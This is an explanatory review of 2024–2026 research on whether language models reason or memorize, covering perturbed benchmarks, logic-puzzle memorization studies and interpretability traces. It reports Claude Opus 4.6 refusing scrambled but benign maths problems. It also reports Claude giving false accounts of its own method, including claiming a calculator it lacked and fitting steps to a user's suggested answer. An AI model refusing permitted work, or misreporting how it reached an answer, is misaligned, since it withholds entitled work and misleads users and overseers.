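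The original paper's strongest finding is that an extra detail could badly mislead the models of 2024, though part of the effect probably came from ambiguous wording. The decline with new numbers is probably real for some small models, but it is modest, and arithmetic accounts for part of it. Neither result supports the general conclusion that language models can't reason. GPT-4o and o1-mini did as well on the new versions as on the originals, and small models whose scores fell five points still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

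### Searching for the hardest version

Random versions of a problem show how a model does on average, but they can miss the ones it is most likely to get wrong. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search for those versions without changing the problem's logic. They give a version a high difficulty score if the model's response to it differs greatly from its correct responses to other versions. The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions with the highest scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a higher difficulty score than a right one 80 percent of the time.

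Searching for versions that the models fail produced drops in accuracy up to five times as large as those from random versions. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The larger drops are also expected, because the search is designed to find failures. It measures the worst case, which matters if someone might choose inputs to cause an error, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a general method. Mondorf and colleagues found that moderately difficult versions mostly led to small arithmetic errors, while the most difficult ones often led to serious failures.

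Another approach is to make the same task longer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this with a problem about which items belong to the same group, using up to 144 items. DeepSeek-V3 did very badly as the problem grew, while DeepSeek-R1, which unlike V3 is trained to reason at length, kept its error rate below 1 percent.

Some tests also make the mathematics harder, which makes scores on the original and rewritten problems less comparable. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from AIME 2024 to be more difficult, and GPT-5's score fell from 93.3 to 86.7 percent, a difference of two problems out of 30.

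### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes reverse the order of the words or letters, mix two problems together, or replace words with their opposites. Others write the text in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it.

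GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost much more accuracy. Qwen3-30B's fell by 47 percent and Nemotron-7B's by 53 percent. These models are probably also much smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show that openness itself caused the larger drops.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it looked like an attempt to get around its restrictions. Judging by the scores alone, Claude would seem to reason about as badly as Nemotron-7B.

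For the other models, a wrong answer could mean that the model failed to read the problem. Tokens often cover several letters, so a change that splits words into single letters gives the models unfamiliar input. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99 percent when the text snaked across the page in rows but 65 percent when it snaked down in columns, although the mathematics was identical. Ordinary typing errors can have a similar effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90 to 70 percent, even when it wrote out its steps.

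Length limits also affect the scores. Golikov and colleagues stopped each response at about 32,000 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and solved none, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit before finishing. The benchmark scores only the final answer. Scoring the decoded text separately would show how often a model recovered the problem but failed to solve it.

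The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes edits by experts that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, rather than layout, while keeping the answer the same. On one competition problem, these edits cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 70 to 20 percent. They come closer to testing reasoning than scrambled letters do, but as with the kiwis, a solver who reads an unstated assumption differently may have reasoned correctly about a different problem.

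## Knights and Knaves: memorizing and reasoning together

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on logic puzzles they had generated themselves. This removed most of the uncertainty about what the models had seen in training, which researchers who tested models on GSM8K and MATH-500 had to infer. The models relied heavily on the puzzles they had seen but also got better at puzzles they hadn't seen.

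### The puzzle and its variants

A Knights and Knaves puzzle is set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each person makes a statement, and the solver must work out who is which. In one two-person puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, so he is claiming that they are the same kind.

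Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two differ, so Jacob's statement is false, but knights can't lie. If Jacob is a knave, the two are the same, so his statement is true, but knaves can't tell the truth. Oliver must therefore be a knight. That makes his statement true, so Jacob is a knave.

Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. A random guess at an eight-person puzzle is right about 0.4 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates and solves puzzles, keeping only those with exactly one solution. They estimate there are about 10<sup>24</sup> eight-person puzzles of the kind they used, so a newly generated one is very unlikely to match a training puzzle.

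The program can also make small changes to a puzzle. When it changes a statement, it looks for a version with a different solution. For example, if Oliver says instead that he and Jacob are both knights, the same argument shows that Oliver is a knight, but now Jacob is one too. Other changes affect only the wording, such as using unusual names or reordering the statements.

### The memorization score

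Xie and colleagues define a memorization score as

accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 40/90, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. The score is simply the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

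A low score is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero. Random errors can also raise the score. If a model has no memory of a puzzle and solves each version independently with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. A score well above that is hard to explain by random errors alone.

But a high score doesn't rule out reasoning. If the 100 puzzles in the example had eight people each, a model that guessed would solve fewer than one of the changed versions on average. The model in the example solved at least 40.

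### What the trained models could do

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They trained a separate copy of each model for each puzzle size, using 1,000 puzzles for most sizes, and kept other puzzles for testing. They trained some copies on only the questions and answers, and others on worked solutions as well.

GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles at some sizes, including three and five people. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorization scores were about 0.5. The trained models generally had higher memorization scores on training puzzles than on test puzzles, which is what memorization would produce. Their scores were also higher when a statement changed than when only the wording did, partly because a recited answer is still correct after a change of wording.

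The models did worst when Xie and colleagues swapped the words "knight" and "knave", so that knaves told the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero. With the words swapped, Oliver in the first puzzle is a knave and Jacob is a knight, so a model that repeated the old answer would get both wrong. A model could also fail by assuming that knights are truthful, as they are in the usual puzzles. Xie and colleagues call this test somewhat adversarial and give it less weight than the others. A comprehension check like the one for base-9 addition would help show whether the models had understood the new definitions.

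Yet training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, including larger ones. In a bigger experiment, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps. It then solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90 percent of puzzles with four or five people.

The same model, trained on 1,000 eight-person puzzles, can therefore count as memorizing if judged by whether it still solves those puzzles after a small change, and as reasoning if judged by whether it has improved at puzzle sizes it never trained on.

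Memorization and reasoning also grew together. As training continued, the memorization score rose, but the model failed a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved when they were changed. Suppose a model first solves 20 of 100 puzzles and still solves 5 of those after they are changed. Its memorization score is 0.15, and it fails 75 percent of the changed versions. If it later solves 90 and still solves 40 of those after they are changed, its score rises to 0.5, but its failure rate drops to 56 percent.

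Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned shortcuts that work only on some puzzles. Better results on new puzzles therefore don't show that the models had learned a complete method.

### Probes and wrong answers

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B by training probes to tell true statements about a puzzle's solution from false ones. In copies of the model trained only on answers, the probes were almost perfectly accurate around the 14th or 15th layer. When the puzzle had more people, the probes reached high accuracy in later layers, as one would expect if harder puzzles need more computation.

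The near-perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xie and colleagues measured it on the same 400 statements they used to train each probe. A probe that reads thousands of internal values can fit 400 labels even if it doesn't generalize to new statements. The comparison with the original Llama3-8B is more useful, because similar probes on that model usually scored below 90 percent. Fine-tuning made a statement's truth easier to read from the model's internal values, but the probes don't show that the model used this information.

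In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people, at least one, in each puzzle. Llama3-8B still got better at test puzzles, which it couldn't have done by memorizing the wrong answers. They suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. But in a five-person puzzle, this procedure reverses three roles on average, so most of the labels were wrong. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to present an answer, although the test prompt included an example of the format.

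GPT-4o-mini improved after training on five-person puzzles when no more than half the answers were wrong. When all the answers were wrong, it didn't improve, and it got worse at some easier puzzles. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that models can learn to reason from wrong answers.

### Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles

The training method also affects how much a model memorizes. In *Logic-RL*, a separate team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 1 to 67 percent. Test accuracy improved with little or no increase in the memorization score. When the team instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, test accuracy rose only slightly and the memorization score rose quickly.

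They conclude that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. However, they fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct response to each puzzle, which may have taught it to reason less. GPT-4o-mini's results with 10,000 puzzles also show that fine-tuning can produce substantial generalization.

The team also reports gains on old AIME and AMC problems, but these are less convincing because a related Qwen2.5 model could complete many such questions from memory.

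### Looking for separate machinery

If a model both memorizes and reasons, it might use different internal parts for each. Xie, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama3-8B. They labelled each three-person training puzzle it had solved "reasoned" if the model also solved a changed version, and "memorized" if it didn't. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's internal signals. Given one puzzle of each kind, the best classifier picked out the memorized one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier using features of the puzzle's text did nearly as well, at 63 percent, so this is only weak evidence of two distinct modes.

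Three later studies intervened in models directly, but each studied a different kind of memory.

**Wrong answers to solvable problems.** In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit addition and gave wrong answers for 5 percent of the training problems. One such problem might be 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485. Every digit of the wrong answer was incorrect, so a model could reproduce it only by memorizing it.

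Early in training, the models gave the correct sums even for the mislabelled problems, and only later learned the wrong answers. The finished addition model still computed the right answer to many of these problems before overriding it. Du and colleagues found this by reading the signals in its intermediate layers as if they were its output. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about half the mislabelled problems and the memorized wrong digit for about 10 percent. At the last layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

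Du and colleagues used a second task to test whether the model needed that computation. They asked it questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew. For questions with a memorized wrong answer, the model could in principle ignore Drew. But when they removed the information about Drew from the model's internal signals, it became noticeably worse at recalling the wrong answer. The effect was larger on questions it answered by reasoning. The circuits for recall and reasoning also overlapped heavily.

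In the addition model, memorization changed how existing neurons responded to particular problems. One neuron was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization, its activity for 3536 + 4028 (7564) fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model give the memorized wrong answer, 6108. Restoring the neurons' earlier activity sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and left ordinary addition almost intact. These models had only four to eight layers and didn't write out steps, so larger models may work differently.

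**Factual questions.** Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal signal at the end of two kinds of question: those that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic, and those that call for memory, such as naming a capital city. They then calculated

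*r* = average signal for reasoning questions − average signal for memory questions.

A model's signal is a long list of numbers, so *r* is a direction in the space of possible signals. Hong and colleagues added a multiple of *r* to the signal while the models answered. Shifting the signal towards reasoning raised Llama3-8B's GSM8K score from 49.0 to 53.1 percent. Shifting it the other way raised the model's score on one set of factual questions from 33.4 to 35.6 percent. Across all the models and tests, the gains ranged from zero to 15.5 points.

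Pushing models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized some GSM8K answers. But GSM-Symbolic has larger numbers, so its problems may simply be easier to disrupt. Their interpretation is also in tension with their method, which used GSM8K as an example of reasoning when calculating the direction.

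The direction may also partly reflect the type of question instead of how the model answers it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a direction in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that separated mathematics problems from factual questions with 99.75 percent accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96 percent. Hong and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, because their direction worked across several subjects and languages, and moving along it changed the models' scores.

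Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the low-curvature directions from the weights in parts of three layers of OLMo-2-7B and measured how much of its original performance the model kept. Curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error changes when its weights are altered in a particular direction. Averaged over a large sample of text, it is high for directions that many passages depend on and low for those that matter to only a few.

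| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages and quotations | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and still worked out what to add, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with precise but rarely used mechanisms. Tracing arithmetic circuits directly is a better way to find out.

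In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner separation in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the supposed recall components lowered recall by 15 percent, and disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14 percent, each with little effect on the other ability. But they used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15 percent drop could be about five answers. They also say that reasoning is concentrated in the later layers, yet two of the three layers they list as specialized for reasoning are near the beginning. The study is therefore weak evidence that recall and reasoning use separate components. The proposed Anchor-Adapter circuit in Qwen2.5-Math doesn't establish this either, because its "leaked" problems may not have been memorized.

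### Where the studies conflict

Du and colleagues found that recall depends on the general computation, while Merullo and colleagues removed most verbatim recall and left logic intact. These results are compatible if the general computation doesn't also depend on recall. Du's models needed the general computation to recall the wrong answers they had memorized, but they could still add after losing those memories.

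The results for arithmetic are harder to reconcile. Removing memories left addition almost unharmed in Du's model, but Merullo's edit damaged both recitation and arithmetic. The difference may come from the training data. Du's model was trained only on addition, so every example used its machinery for adding. OLMo-2 was trained on general text, where exact sums are much rarer, and Merullo's edit removes whatever the model uses rarely. The results for facts fit this explanation. The edit hardly affected the most common kinds of fact, but accuracy on one of the rarest, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78 percent. The weights removed by the edit may therefore be specialized rather than a store of memories.

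Hong and colleagues seem to disagree with Du more directly. They describe reasoning and memory as modes that a model can move between, and they found that moving a model away from reasoning improved its recall. In Du's experiment, disrupting reasoning made recall worse. But the two groups mean different things by "memorization". Hong and colleagues define it as failing on changed versions of a problem, yet they mostly used factual questions to find the direction in which they move the model. Recalling a fact such as the name of a capital city need not depend on a calculation, because a model can't calculate it. Du's models, by contrast, memorized wrong answers to problems they could already solve.

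Merullo's table also shows that one edit can affect different kinds of memory differently, since the model kept most of its factual recall but little of its verbatim recall. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" only for reproducing text almost exactly, which covers Merullo's passages but not a fact that a model can give in answer to many different questions.

Hong and colleagues count GSM8K as reasoning, while Merullo's results place arithmetic closer to recall. The sheep problem suggests that both can be partly right, because a model has to work out the steps and then do the sums, and an edit can damage one ability without damaging the other.

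Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in task and definition, but these don't show whether a model ever retrieves a stored answer instead of reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) tested this with a new benchmark and found that direct recall of facts is not the main way memory biases reasoning in recent models. Xie's fine-tuned models would allow a more direct test, because researchers know which puzzles the models were trained on and can generate new ones of the same kind. If Merullo's edit removed the models' advantage on the training puzzles but left their accuracy on new puzzles unchanged, that would be good evidence that recall depends on some weights that reasoning doesn't need.

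## Addition and short inferences traced inside models

Merullo's edit damaged both recitation and arithmetic in OLMo-2, but it couldn't show whether the model had stored the answers to its sums or calculated them. Other groups have tried to find out by tracing single sums and short inferences through a model, one component at a time. Most of the mechanisms they found neither retrieve a stored answer nor follow a textbook method, so it is hard to say whether they count as reasoning.

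### One subtraction in Llama3-8B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Llama3-8B reads every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so this prompt has four tokens, and the model must produce 158 without writing out any steps. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, choosing only prompts that the model answered correctly.

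They found the circuit by activation patching, copying in one component's signal at a time from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer *r* (158) towards the other answer *r*′ (38):

*E* = ½ [(*P*<sub>after</sub>(*r*′) − *P*<sub>before</sub>(*r*′)) / *P*<sub>before</sub>(*r*′) + (*P*<sub>before</sub>(*r*) − *P*<sub>after</sub>(*r*)) / *P*<sub>after</sub>(*r*)].

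Suppose the copied signal raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and cuts that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, so the component scores their average, 1.5. A component that isn't involved in the calculation scores about zero.

A few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs at that position compute the answer, starting around the middle of the network. A probe could read the answer there accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

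Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance. They based this figure on logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, rather than on the share of correct answers. The token with the highest logit is the most probable. They replaced all signals outside the circuit with averages over many prompts and divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. They then rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every signal averaged scores 0. A wrong answer can win by a small margin, so the circuit could get more than 4 percent of answers wrong and still score 0.96. The score does show that the circuit keeps the correct answer's logit at or near the highest.

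### A bag of heuristics

About 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt to find out what it does. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even, and often provide information that later layers use.

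No single rule of this kind gives 158, but several together can. In a simplified example, one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 130 to 160. 158 is the only result that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

Neurons that respond to a range of results are good evidence against recall of whole sums. A neuron that responds to every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 isn't storing one of those subtractions. To respond correctly to 226 − 68, its input must also combine the two numbers, so the model must already have done a rough subtraction by that point.

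Their knockout tests support the idea that the rules produce the answers. When they switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other prompts. The model still solved most of the affected prompts because each one depends on several rules. Switching off neurons chosen to fit a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

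The account explains the model's mistakes less well. If the model fails because it lacks a rule for some prompts, the prompts it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons, but they had more. The neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on those prompts, though a slight difference in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers doesn't explain much.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The rules appeared gradually, and switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, they could only start at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, so it might have relied on recall before then.

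Researchers chose the types of rule in advance. A program then assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted, and 91 percent of the important neurons fitted at least one type. A different list of types might lead to a different description of the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that a model reading numbers one digit at a time might learn another method, since column addition depends on separating the digits.

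### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also adds with partial rules, but these fit together more neatly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, the researchers first trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs with 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced each other on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

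Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

This combination is a sound method as long as the estimate is off by less than five. Claude uses some memorized facts, such as the last digit of 6 plus 9, but so does a child who has learned the addition table. The main difference from school arithmetic is that Claude doesn't carry.

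When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, however, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths as before. Claude had given the usual explanation of addition, which it could have learned from its training text, rather than describing its own method. A model's account of how it solved a problem is therefore poor evidence about its reasoning, even when the answer and the explanation are both arithmetically correct.

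The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the feature helped predict an end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped Claude predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

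This reuse is better evidence of a general skill than the sum alone, because a rule that Claude had learned only for prompts of the form "36+59=" should not affect a citation. Claude can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3 in computer code, it used the sum, 9, to reach 27.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have reached "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by recalling a sentence that mentions Dallas and Austin together.

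The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. In a more direct test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer. But Claude also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so recall and inference both contributed.

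Claude also chose a rhyming word in advance when writing a poem. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet, its features for "rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it", were active and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for another word at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or their method may miss some of the planning.

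The same method also tests whether a model's written steps match the computation behind them. In the one example where they matched, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. It found the square root of 64, which is 8, and got the same result for that step when the user suggested a different final answer.

In the other two examples, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In the other, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. A later step multiplied the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the suggested answer changed, the written steps changed to reach the new one.

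These are only three examples, on prompts the researchers chose because they expected such results. They show that the same model's written steps can be faithful or unfaithful, but not how often each happens.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are a selected sample. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small part of the computation. Their findings show that Claude can make a two-step inference internally, but not that it usually does.

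### Logic in four steps

*A Implies B* (2024) found something closer to a step-by-step method in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. After a few worked examples, a model should write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true".

To choose that first letter, Gemma-2-9B uses four groups of attention heads, mostly in this order:

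1. Some heads find the rule that matches the question.
2. Others carry information about the rule to the position where the answer will begin.
3. A third group finds the relevant facts.
4. The last group picks the letter to write.

The researchers checked this by running the model on a problem that asked about C and replacing the signals of all but 13 heads with signals from a run that asked about E. The 13 heads preserved 94 percent of the model's usual preference for the correct letter. When the researchers also replaced the signals of any one of the four groups, most or all of the preference disappeared, and in three cases the model favoured the wrong letter.

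The MLPs, which contributed most to Llama's subtraction, played only a small part here. This is largely because subtraction produces a number that isn't in the prompt, while the first letter of a proof is already there and the model only has to find it. The circuit therefore shows a model selecting the right rule and fact in a sensible order. The researchers didn't trace the rest of the proof in the same detail, but they found that the model reused the first and last groups of heads there.

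Models with a clearer sequence of internal steps didn't do better, and a clear sequence was neither necessary for good performance nor enough to guarantee it. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83 percent of these problems, and Mistral-7B for about 70 percent. Some tiny models that the researchers trained only on this task were almost perfect, even though their steps were mixed together and harder to separate.

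### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) examines the inside of a model as it follows a changed rule for addition. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. The expected answer is 7, because the answer in each example is one more than the true sum. With 16 examples, the model got 86 percent of these problems right.

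The model seems to do ordinary addition first and then adjust the result. At each example, some attention heads detect the difference between the given answer and the one the model predicted. Six other heads carry this difference to the new problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of those six heads with the heads' output on ordinary sums, accuracy on the changed task fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model got every ordinary sum right. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

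Each head contributes only part of "add one". Given the number *x*, one head favours *x* + 1, another favours all larger digits, and others make *x* or *x* − 1 less likely. To test their combined effect, Ye and colleagues used a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". The six heads, together with three weaker ones, pushed the model towards 4.

The same six heads help with addition in base 8, which is similar to the base-9 task that Wu and colleagues used. Gemma again starts from the ordinary sum and tries to correct it. The table gives results for three kinds of two-digit sum, with 100 problems of each kind and 32 worked examples in every prompt.

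| Units add up to | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Correctly adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |

A correct shortcut for sums like these is to add 2 to the ordinary answer whenever the units digits add up to 8 or more. Gemma can add 2, but it usually fails to recognize when it should. Sums of the first kind, which Wu and colleagues left out of their test, would hide this failure.

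Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy can hide flawed reasoning. Here, sorting the problems into three kinds was enough to reveal the flaw, and the internal evidence provided an explanation. That explanation may also account for part of GPT-4's trouble with unusual bases, though GPT-4 is a different model and Wu and colleagues told it the rule instead of making it infer one.

### Tracing answers to training documents

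*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines the training data instead of the model's components. The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For 40 mathematical and 40 factual questions per model, it estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the response.

The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. That would cost far too much, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

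*I* = −∇*f*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*.

Here *L* is the model's prediction error on the document, *f* measures how well the model predicts the response, and *H* is the curvature of the overall error. The term −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L* estimates how the model's weights would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇*f* estimates how that shift would have changed *f*.

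For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. In most cases, documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. The most influential documents for calculating the slope of a line often explained the method or contained code for it.

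Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving particular answers. Their study is good evidence against recall on these questions, which were simple tasks that the models usually got right, but it doesn't show what kind of procedure the models learned. Many documents could also have contributed to a bag of heuristics, since a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 might develop from thousands of different subtractions. The study therefore fits Nikankin's account about as well as it fits a general algorithm.

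### Which mechanisms count as reasoning

Whether a mechanism counts as reasoning depends on each team's standard as well as its experimental results. Nikankin and colleagues compare Llama's method with the column addition that children learn, and find that it falls short. Lindsey and colleagues call the Dallas inference genuine two-step reasoning because the answer depends on an intermediate step. Ruis and colleagues propose that reasoning should draw a little on each of many documents, and then find that pattern.

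Whether a mechanism counts as reasoning can depend on the standard used. Llama and Claude both add by combining the rough size of numbers with more exact properties. Neither reasons about sums if the standard is column addition, but Claude does by the standard of the Dallas experiment, because its answer depends on intermediate results. A person who estimates that 36 plus 59 is a bit over 90 and then works out the last digit hasn't used column addition either, but few people would deny that this is reasoning.

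A more useful test of an internal explanation is whether it predicts which new problems the model will get wrong. The base-8 study does well because it identifies the sums on which Gemma fails to adjust. The cosine example also does well, because Claude's written steps followed each new suggestion as predicted. The bag of heuristics does less well, since it barely distinguishes the prompts Llama gets right from those it gets wrong. This test shows how far to trust the model's answers, though it doesn't settle whether a mechanism counts as reasoning.

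The choice of method also affects what researchers can find. Lindsey and colleagues trace the MLPs but take as given which tokens the attention heads attend to. Their method would largely miss a mechanism like the one in *A Implies B*, which depends mainly on how attention heads select those tokens.

### From one token to a long chain of thought

Most of these traces explain how a model chooses a single token: a number, a digit, a city or the first letter of a proof. A model that writes a long chain of thought chooses thousands of tokens, and each choice can use everything written so far. The written steps can together follow a method even if no single choice contains it.

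A model that adds two 20-digit numbers by writing out each column and carry might find every one-digit sum with a bag of heuristics and still follow the complete school algorithm on the page. Finding heuristics in Llama's answer to "226 - 68 =" therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an algorithm when it can write out its steps. *A Implies B* similarly notes that its problems are limited compared with what models trained to reason at length can do, and that longer chains still need testing.

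However, the cosine examples show that a model can write steps that play no part in finding its answer. To establish that a long chain of thought is a real method, researchers would have to show that the written steps form a method and that later steps depend on earlier ones. They can partly test this dependence without looking inside the model, by changing a step and checking how the later steps change, as Nwadike and colleagues proposed. That test can miss a model that computes the answer internally and detects that the altered step is wrong.

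### The state of the method in late 2026

Researchers can now read more of what happens inside large models, but the main groups have moved away from trying to explain them completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team wrote that it now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

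One reason for the change is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes internal evidence more important for judging how a model reached its answer, although finding and explaining unwanted behaviour now takes priority over tracing complete mechanisms.

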